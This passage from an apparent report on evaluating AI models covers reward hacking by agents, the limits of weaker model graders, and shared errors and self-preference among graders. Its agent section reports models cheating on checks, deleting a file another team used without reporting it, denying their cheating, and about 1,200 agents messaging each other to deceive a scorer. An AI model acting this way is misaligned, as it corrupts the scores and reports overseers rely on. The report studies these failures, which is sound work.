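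The question-answering experiments can't support the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is as large as the table suggests. The programming result is stronger, because running a program always gives some information about whether it works. But the researchers built the graders' habits into the reward: they rewarded programs that passed simple tests, then asked people who wrote simple tests to judge them. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly but is weaker evidence about developers who train on thorough tests, and the control trained on true correctness also suggests caution about applying the result to them.

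In the failed replication, nobody showed the repaired model's answers to people, so it is unknown whether the 28% that were still wrong were more convincing than wrong answers had been before. If graders had accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured with the general reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, the rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% would still have reduced undetected errors from about 24 to about 20 per hundred answers. The model would then have been somewhat safer to use, even though graders would have missed a larger share of its errors, making it harder to evaluate.

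The risk therefore depends largely on how often real training resembles the faulty setup. If the model can find the right answer and the rater can recognise it, being right is the easier way to earn a reward, as the repaired run showed. But raters who can't follow the argument reward how the answer looks, even when they have all the documents. A non-specialist rating a research-level proof is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products that companies optimised for their users' feedback. They doubt, however, that Wen's experiment shows how strong the incentive is when paid annotators give the ratings.

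### Agents that game automatic checks

Newer evidence comes mostly from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A program or another model often decides whether an agent has succeeded, replacing the human approval in the scheme above. An agent that passes the check without doing the task gets a reward it hasn't earned. Researchers also call this reward hacking, using the term more broadly than Chandna and colleagues do. An agent may do this deliberately or because it misunderstands the rules, but the effect on the reported score is the same.

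The safety testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
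| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of models next to each other in the table is uncertain. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

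"Cheating" here includes more than fooling a grader. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An evaluation that measured only the freed space would count this as a success, but the user would mainly complain about the damage. The rates in the table therefore don't directly measure how much scores are inflated.

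In Gray Swan's tests, the companies with the most capable models also had the models that cheated least, although more capable models are better at finding loopholes and might be expected to cheat more. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index of capability, and in October it ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI made the five highest-scoring models in the index and the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Google's best model scored 50, and the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Newer models also tended to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated less than 20% of the time, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

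This doesn't mean that capability makes a model honest. Two companies that are ahead in capability may simply have put more work into preventing cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and attributes the differences largely to training methods. In one case, similar to that of the missing stories, a setup mistake had made a task impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A single incident proves little, but it fits the idea that models are more inclined to game a check when they can't pass it honestly.

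A model's situation also affects whether it cheats, even after its training is finished. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what other agents had done. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing.

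Many of Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so a low cheating rate in single-agent tests may not hold for teams. Faisal reports a similar case outside an experiment. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

For evaluation, how often models cheat matters less than how often they cheat undetected. A model that cheats in 1% of runs and is never caught distorts its score more than one that cheats in 20% and is caught nearly every time. A published rate includes only the cheating that testers detected, so the rate could fall because the cheating has become subtler. AISI therefore describes its figures as lower bounds, and warns that the consequences could grow without any rise in the rate of cheating if stronger models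 find methods that are harder to detect.

Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. This review slows evaluations, while faster releases put outside testers under pressure to finish sooner.

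## How much a weaker grader can save when the model is stronger

Having experts check every answer is slow, and relying on a model grader gives a biased score. A compromise is to have the grader mark thousands of answers and the experts a few hundred, then use the experts' verdicts to correct the grader's. This gives an unbiased score however bad the grader is. But Dorner and colleagues proved that it saves at most half of the expert work when the grader is no more accurate than the model being tested, which is likely when that model is new and better than any available grader.

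### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few expert labels

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The grader marks a large number of the model's answers. Experts label a smaller random sample, which the grader marks as well. With 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", the estimate of true accuracy is

average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (expert label − verdict) on the labelled answers.

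The second term estimates the grader's bias and removes it. Model B from the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and its grader accepts 95% of its correct answers but detects only 17% of its wrong ones. The grader marks 20,000 answers and accepts 92.6%. Experts label another 200 and find 161 correct, while the grader accepts 186 of the same 200. The correction is (161 − 186) ÷ 200, or −12.5 points, which lowers the estimate from 92.6% to 80.1%.

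The estimate is unbiased because it adds the grader's average verdict on one set of answers and subtracts its average verdict on another. Both sets are drawn at random from the same model's answers, so the two averages have the same expected value and cancel on average. This leaves the average expert label, whose expected value is the true accuracy. The grader's quality doesn't affect this result, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the grader's verdicts were random.

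The method depends on random sampling. If experts label only the answers that look doubtful, they will find more errors than they would in a random sample, and the correction will bias the score. Evaluators control the sampling, so this is the easiest assumption to guarantee. The method also treats expert labels as ground truth, so a blind spot the experts share will bias the corrected score.

### Where the saving comes from

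An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The average of the 200 expert labels alone, 80.5%, is also unbiased, so the 20,000 cheap verdicts are worth having only if they reduce the scatter. Rearranging the formula shows how they can:

estimate = average expert label + λ × (average verdict on unlabelled answers − average verdict on labelled answers).

With λ = 1, this is the same estimate as before. The bracket measures whether the experts got an unusually good or bad batch of answers. If the grader accepts more of the labelled answers than of the rest, the batch was probably better than average, and the formula lowers the experts' average slightly. The right size for this adjustment depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the truth, so the evaluator can choose a λ other than 1. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased because the bracket's expected value is zero.

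Let *t* be the expert label, *v* the verdict and *n* the number of labels. If cheap verdicts are unlimited, their average on the unlabelled answers has no scatter, and the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*t*) − 2λ Cov(*t*, *v*) + λ² Var(*v*)] ÷ *n*.

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(*t*, *v*) ÷ Var(*v*), and then equals Var(*t*)(1 − ρ²) ÷ *n*. Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if the verdicts carry no information. Expert labels alone give a variance of Var(*t*) ÷ *n*. The grader therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so *n* labels with the grader give the same variance as *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels without it. When the number of grader verdicts, *N*, is limited, ρ² is multiplied by *N*/(*N* + *n*), so nine verdicts for every label give 90% of the possible reduction.

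The correlation follows from the model's true accuracy and the grader's two rates:

ρ² = *b*(1 − *b*)(*p* + *q* − 1)² ÷ [reported score × (1 − reported score)].

For the three invented models from the earlier example, this gives:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| Grader's detection rate | 68% | 17% | 17% |
| Verdicts that agree with ground truth | 81.2% | 79.4% | 93.4% |
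| ρ² | 0.364 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Labels needed to do the work of 1,000 | 636 | 966 | 994 |

The grader saves more than a third of the expert labels for A and almost none for B and C, although it is correct most often on C. For B, the best λ is about 0.28. An evaluator who left λ at 1 would get a variance 19% higher than with no grader.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can have a lower variance than this one if it uses only accept-or-reject verdicts and a random sample of labels. They calculated the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, and found that it equals the variance above.

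### The factor-of-two limit

According to the main theorem, if the agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true accuracy, then ρ² is at most one half. The weaker grader can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many of its verdicts the evaluator collects.

Dorner and colleagues prove this by maximising ρ² over one quantity at a time and checking every candidate for the maximum. A shorter proof takes three steps and is similar to the one they use for graders that report probabilities.

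The grader's verdicts divide the answers into an accepted pile and a rejected pile. Let *x* be the share of correct answers in a pile. The variance that the verdicts leave unexplained, *U*, is the average of *x*(1 − *x*) over the two piles, weighted by their size. Then 1 − ρ² = *U* ÷ [*b*(1 − *b*)].

Next, we guess that every answer in a pile is correct if most are correct, and wrong if most are wrong. These guesses fail on a share of the pile equal to the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*. The larger of the two is at least one half, so their product, *x*(1 − *x*), is at least half the smaller one. *U* is therefore at least half the failure rate of the guesses.

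Finally, the guesses are wrong at least as often as the model is. Following the grader's verdicts gives the grader's error rate, which is at least 1 − *b* by assumption. Calling every answer correct gives an error rate of exactly 1 − *b*. Reversing the verdicts or calling every answer wrong gives an error rate of at least one half, which is no lower. So *U* is at least (1 − *b*)/2, 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2*b*), and a label used with the grader is worth at most 2*b* labels used without it.

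A weaker grader can reduce the number of expert labels needed by less than a factor of two. A job that needs 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 625 if the model is right 80% of the time, 526 if it is right 95% of the time, and 500 as its accuracy approaches 100%. To reach the limit at 80%, the grader must detect every wrong answer and reject a quarter of the correct ones. Most model graders that read and judge answers instead err by accepting wrong ones.

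A low detection rate also limits the savings. As long as the acceptance and detection rates average at least 50%, ρ² can't exceed the smaller rate. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B detected 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong mathematics solutions, so each expert label used with that grader would be as informative as at most 1.2 expert labels used alone. If premise 2 is right and errors become harder to detect, the weaker grader's verdicts will become less useful for correcting scores as the scores need more correction.

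The theorem doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with the factors of a large number. Dorner and colleagues give a more general version that covers this case. If the grader makes at least half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is four instead of two, and if it makes at least a tenth as many, the limit is 20. Evaluators can tell which case applies by using the expert labels to estimate the model's accuracy and the grader's agreement rate.

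The theorem limits the proportion of labels saved. The number needed before any saving depends on whether the evaluator wants a fixed margin of error or one proportional to the error rate. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 1,000 labels give a margin of error of about 2.5 points. For a model that is right 98% of the time, 120 labels give the same margin, but that margin is larger than the 2% error rate itself. Estimating the error rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 250 labels for the first model and 3,000 for the second.

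### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated ρ for leading models of mid-2024 and used it to find the largest possible saving from a grader. On MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, the grader answered each question itself, and its answers served as the answer key. With the grader's help, each expert label was worth fewer than two expert labels used alone in every pairing except when the strongest models graded the far weaker Llama 2-7B. The figure was often well below two, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model.

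On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 each chose the better of two chatbot replies. The value of a label came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On a third benchmark, TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the test graded the weakest.

They also tried two ways of getting more out of the grader. The first used the probability the grader gave to the model's answer instead of a plain yes or no. This consistently helped, but when Llama 3.1-405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5, a label used with the grader was still worth fewer than two labels without it. The second treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a grader that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the saving did not exceed a factor of two in any subject. When those two models graded GPT-4, the saving exceeded that factor in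 six subjects for one and in one subject for the other.

These models are old, and matching answers to a key is a simple kind of grading, so the exact figures may not hold for current graders that reason at length. The theorem doesn't depend on the kind of grader or its age, so it also applies to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

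Developers of model graders usually defend them by reporting how often they agree with experts, but that figure determines neither the saving nor the ranking. In the opening example, two graders each agreed with the truth 84% of the time on a model with 80% accuracy. The lenient one, which detected 40% of errors, reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 814. The strict one, which detected all errors but rejected a fifth of the correct answers, reduces it to 556. A grader can even have a high agreement rate and save nothing. If it accepts nine answers in ten at random and the model is right 90% of the time, it agrees with the truth 82% of the time. Its score is unbiased, but its verdicts contain no information about whether any particular answer is correct.

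An agreement rate of 85% guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart, because the grader can get 15 verdicts in a hundred wrong for each model. A model with 60% accuracy scores 75% if the grader accepts 15 of its wrong answers, which puts it ahead of a model with 85% accuracy that scores 70% because 15 of its correct answers were rejected. The worse model can therefore rank higher even when its true accuracy is 25 points lower.

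A weaker grader can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the grader answers 70 of them correctly. Three better models answer the same 70 correctly, plus another 5, 15 and 25. The grader marks those extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks the models' wrong answers correct because they match its own. It therefore reports scores of 95%, 85% and 75% for models whose true scores are 75%, 85% and 95%.

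Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but Mania and Sra found in 2020 that the better of two classifiers tends to be better on nearly every individual item. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3-70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the key for ranking the ten best models on MMLU. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not reversed.

High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. In another test on MMLU, an artificial grader gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly because random mistakes lowered every model's score about equally. An evaluator who could assume that a grader's mistakes don't depend on which model is answering could rank models without expert labels, given enough questions. But checking this assumption requires expert labels for each model, and it is often false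 because graders share mistakes with the models they grade.

### Closely matched models

Developers mostly use graders to compare similar models, such as two versions of the same model with slightly different training. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular automatic evaluations can do this. They compared the evaluations' rankings with Chatbot Arena's using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

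The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval has a model grader compare each model's replies with those of a fixed reference model and reports how often the model wins. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.869 across all models, but 0.730 for pairs of models less than 10 points apart, 0.517 for pairs less than 5 points apart, and 0.196 for pairs less than 2 points apart. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 60% of the pairs in that last group correctly, compared with 93% of all pairs. Research papers typically report improvements of about 2 points with this evaluation. The correlation for Arena-Hard, another such evaluation, fell from 0.773 to 0.207.

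Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any noisy measure does worse on close pairs, and Chatbot Arena's own scores are least certain there. Its votes also record which reply people prefer, so the study doesn't show how well graders rank models by correctness. Still, the overall correlation mostly reflects much easier comparisons, so it gives a developer little reason to trust a 2-point gain.

The choice of reference model matters too. Xu and colleagues took human votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked models only by their wins against a single reference. Even with human votes, none of the ten references they tried gave a correlation above 0.6 with the official ranking. The lowest correlation, 0.40, came from the version of GPT-4 that AlpacaEval uses. Two models that lose nearly every comparison with a much stronger reference get almost the same score, even if one is better than the other.

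A grader can also struggle to choose between two answers from one model. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, so that style would give few clues to which was right. GPT-4o and many other strong models of 2024 picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. When a grader can only guess, ρ is zero and its verdicts save nothing, but these pairs test the hardest part of a grader's job, and most evaluations also contain easier answers. The pairs are probably harder for GPT-4o than for other graders, since they come from questions it couldn't answer reliably.

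### When a trained grader meets newer models

Evaluators could save far more than half of the labels if they measured a grader's error rates once and reused them for every later model. Some developers also train a small model to grade, which requires many labels at the start and few afterwards. Both approaches depend on the grader doing as well on future models' answers as on those it has already seen.

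Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this by training three small models as graders to choose between a right and a wrong answer written by the same model. The answers were to olympiad-style mathematics problems and came from two groups of models. The weaker, mostly older group solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger, mostly newer group solved 42% to 50%. The graders were tested on the same questions for both groups, none of which were in the graders' training data. A grader got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

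The table gives the results for the training method that usually worked best, which combined imitating good explanations with learning to prefer them over bad ones.

| Grader built on | Untrained: weaker → stronger models' answers | Trained on weaker models: weaker → stronger models' answers | Trained on stronger models: stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 58.5% → 55.3% | 59.3% |
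| Ministral-8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 71.4% → 65.2% | 71.1% |

Graders trained on the weaker models' answers did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the stronger models' answers across all nine combinations of model and training method. Their average drop was 3.6 points, and untrained graders dropped by 3.5. Singh and colleagues treat the trained graders' drop as a failure to generalise to newer answers, but the untrained graders had no training to go out of date. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the stronger models' answers being harder to judge, which supports premise 2.

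The better evidence of ageing comes from retraining. Graders trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on such answers than graders trained on the weaker models' answers. The same retraining usually made little difference or did slight harm on the weaker models' answers, so it didn't produce better graders all round. The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the drops were smaller, at most 1.8 points.

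New questions were a bigger problem for the graders than new models were. Almost all of the trained mathematics graders did worse on questions outside their training set, in one case by 10 points. An evaluator who tests a grader on questions it was trained on will therefore overestimate how well it will do on a new benchmark.

A loss of a few points in accuracy can matter because small errors in the assumed rates can make a corrected score very inaccurate, as the example of model B showed. Assuming that the old rates still hold saves the most labels, but an evaluator can check that assumption only by labeling some of the new model's outputs. A modest random sample would reveal a large change in the rates but could easily miss a change of a few points.

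### Assuming limits on the grader's errors

An evaluator who doesn't know a grader's exact error rates can still assume that they lie within certain bounds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that considers only rates within these bounds. It searches for the combination of true accuracy, acceptance rate and detection rate that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most likely. The bounds rule out implausible combinations that a small sample might otherwise suggest.

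For each rate, the method uses only the expert-labelled answers to calculate bounds that should contain the true value with 75% probability. The bounds narrow as more answers are labelled. Shen and colleagues also have a version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group, because a grader may be reliable only when it is confident.

In tests, the basic method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't sort answers into groups. The version with groups reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Since this error normally shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, a 30% reduction has the same effect as adding about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

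This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, which covers only unbiased methods. Shen and colleagues reduce scatter by accepting some bias when the true rates lie outside the bounds. That can be worthwhile for a single score, but it is riskier for a ranking, because the bias can differ between models and more verdicts from the weaker grader won't remove it.

Bounds taken from the same labels also add no new information about the grader. Bounds from other sources could add some, such as a reliable finding that a grader always detects at least 60% of errors of a certain kind, but they have to be tight to be useful. If model B's grader accepts 95% of correct answers and an evaluator knows only that it detects between 10% and 30% of errors, a reported score of 92.6% is compatible with any true accuracy from 52% to 90%.

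Checking a bound on a grader's detection rate requires wrong answers, and better models produce fewer of them. If a model is right 98% of the time, 1,000 expert labels will reveal about 20 errors. If the grader caught 8 of those, the 75% range for its detection rate would still run from about 29% to 53%.

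## Graders that make the same mistakes as the model

If one grader misses too many errors, an evaluator can add more graders and reject any answer that at least one of them rejects. Suppose three graders each miss 30% of a model's wrong answers. If their misses are independent, the panel misses only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the wrong answers. If all three miss the same ones, the panel still misses 30%, as many as a single grader would.

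Real graders usually fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two graders with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

share of errors that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *c* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)],

where *c* is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 30%, this comes to 9% plus 21% times *c*. The pair misses 9% of errors if *c* is 0, 17.4% if it is 0.4, and 30% if it is 1.

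Graders also need to be independent of the model they grade. A grader that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the model.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann dealt with this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), where they compared image-recognition programs with people. Their measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong, and then corrects for chance:

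error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. On 100 questions, each model makes ten errors and they share five, compared with one by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for equally accurate models, error consistency is the value we would expect if the second model copied the first model's result on that share of questions, here 44%, and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

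Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to language models. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ, but a grader that reaches a different wrong answer may still reject the model's. The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with *k* options, the chance agreement is

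*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA then uses the same correction as error consistency.

In the example of two models with five shared errors, suppose that each question has ten options and the models are always certain of their answers. CAPA is 0.47 if they choose the same wrong option all five times and 0.21 if they choose different wrong options each time.

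Both measures can mislead someone who is choosing a grader. Klein and colleagues point out that error consistency can't be high when the two accuracies differ a lot, and that their concerns also apply to Goel's version. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the grader would answer 60% correctly but get every question wrong that the model gets wrong. Their error consistency is only 0.29, but a grader that relies on its own answers could miss all of the model's errors.

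CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If two identical models give 80% to the correct option on every two-choice question, their CAPA is 0. If they are instead always certain and right 80% of the time, their CAPA is 1.

### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether graders favour models similar to themselves, using 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that also make sense without answer options. They measured similarity and true accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. Nine model graders then judged the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer.

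Graders tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good grader and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine graders. Similarity therefore accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy did not explain. The larger Qwen and Llama graders were less affected than the smallest ones.

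In one case, Qwen2.5-72B graded a smaller model from its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, above the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Shared errors are a plausible mechanism, though. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers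 counted as wrong where the key was wrong.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether shared errors in one subject predict lenient grading in another. They measured how often 18 models failed together on biology and psychology questions, beyond what the questions' difficulty would predict, and gave more weight to failures on easy questions. Three of the models then graded answers to law and business questions. The measure correlated at 0.51 with the graders' tendency to accept too many of a particular model's wrong answers, and at 0.44 when they graded mathematics. Plain correlation between the models' errors barely predicted this tendency, with a correlation of 0.06 on law and business.

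The result depends on details of the method. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the correlation in mathematics fell from 0.44 to 0.03. Kuai and colleagues also measured leniency by the share of accepted answers that were correct, which is lower for a weaker model even if the grader treats every model alike. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, 90% of the answers it accepts are correct for a model with 80% accuracy, but only 69% for a model with 50% accuracy. Some of the apparent leniency may therefore reflect low accuracy.

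Graders can also prefer their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller (by about 8%) when graders could see the names. Removing the scoring rubric didn't reduce it either.

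The size of this preference varies. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports self-preference in five of six graders and almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, found no grader that met their criterion for favouring its own family, but their study was a small pilot on dental coaching and had no expert marks for comparison. None of these results shows how much self-preference comes from shared mistakes and how much from favouring familiar wording.

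### Whether better models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues also looked for a trend across 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Sorting by accuracy largely avoids the mismatch problem, and leaving out models from the same developer removes most close relatives. Stronger models may also be more confident, which alone could raise CAPA, but the researchers found consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

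Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared features such as developer. Goel and colleagues also used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

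Faulty answer keys could produce such a trend even if models shared no blind spots. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, and every model answers those three correctly but is marked wrong. Suppose also that all other errors are independent.

| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors per model | 50 | 10 |
| Apparent errors caused by the key | 3 | 3 |
| Apparent errors in common | 25.8 | 3.5 |
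| Apparent errors in common by chance | 25 | 1 |
| Error consistency | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The stronger models seem to share many more mistakes, but only because the faulty questions account for a larger fraction of their few errors. This is a serious concern for recent models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited error cases from six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of them to flaws in the benchmarks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found 160 suspicious questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong, including one where all of them chose the same wrong option.

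However, the key may still be right even when all the models agree on an answer that contradicts it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that all the usable model answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key on 8.9% of the questions in a visual benchmark. The paper calls these questions only candidates for correction, because models often make the same mistakes.

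Other evidence suggests that faulty keys aren't the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models that estimated rough quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. Small models make many errors of their own, though, so errors in the key would matter less for them than for the best models. Gorbett and colleagues also tested simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes, such as "61 is larger than 72", and still found an average correlation of 0.28 between models' errors.

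Forecasts can be graded without an answer key, because events settle the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction and the human figures come from other studies.

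*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) has the broadest data on recent models, covering 67 models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A program marked the answers by matching them to a key, and the best model scored only 83.6%, so the program may have failed to recognise correct answers to some of the 17.

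The format of the questions strongly affected how many of them every model got wrong. When models had to write their own answers to 79 graduate-level science questions, there were ten (12.7%) that no model got right. When the questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right. Multiple choice hides the questions that no model can answer, because in a large group some model will usually guess right. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be about one in three million.

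Chen's data show that recent models still fail on the same questions as each other, but they don't show whether this happens more than it did with earlier models. A better test of the trend would compare several generations of models on questions that experts had checked.

### Graders from other developers

The simplest remedy is to choose a grader from a different company. This should reduce self-preference and leniency towards closely related models, but it does much less to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families by having pairs of them judge the same claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a linear probe. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was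 only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

The formula for two graders shows why the benefit is so small. If both miss 30% of errors and the correlation between their misses falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the share that both miss falls from 17.4% to 15.3%. Reducing each grader's miss rate to 20%, with the correlation still at 0.4, lowers it to 10.4%. An evaluator would therefore often do better to choose a more accurate grader than one from a different family. The share of false claims accepted by both graders also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family is a poor guide to how a particular pair will do.

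### Panels of graders

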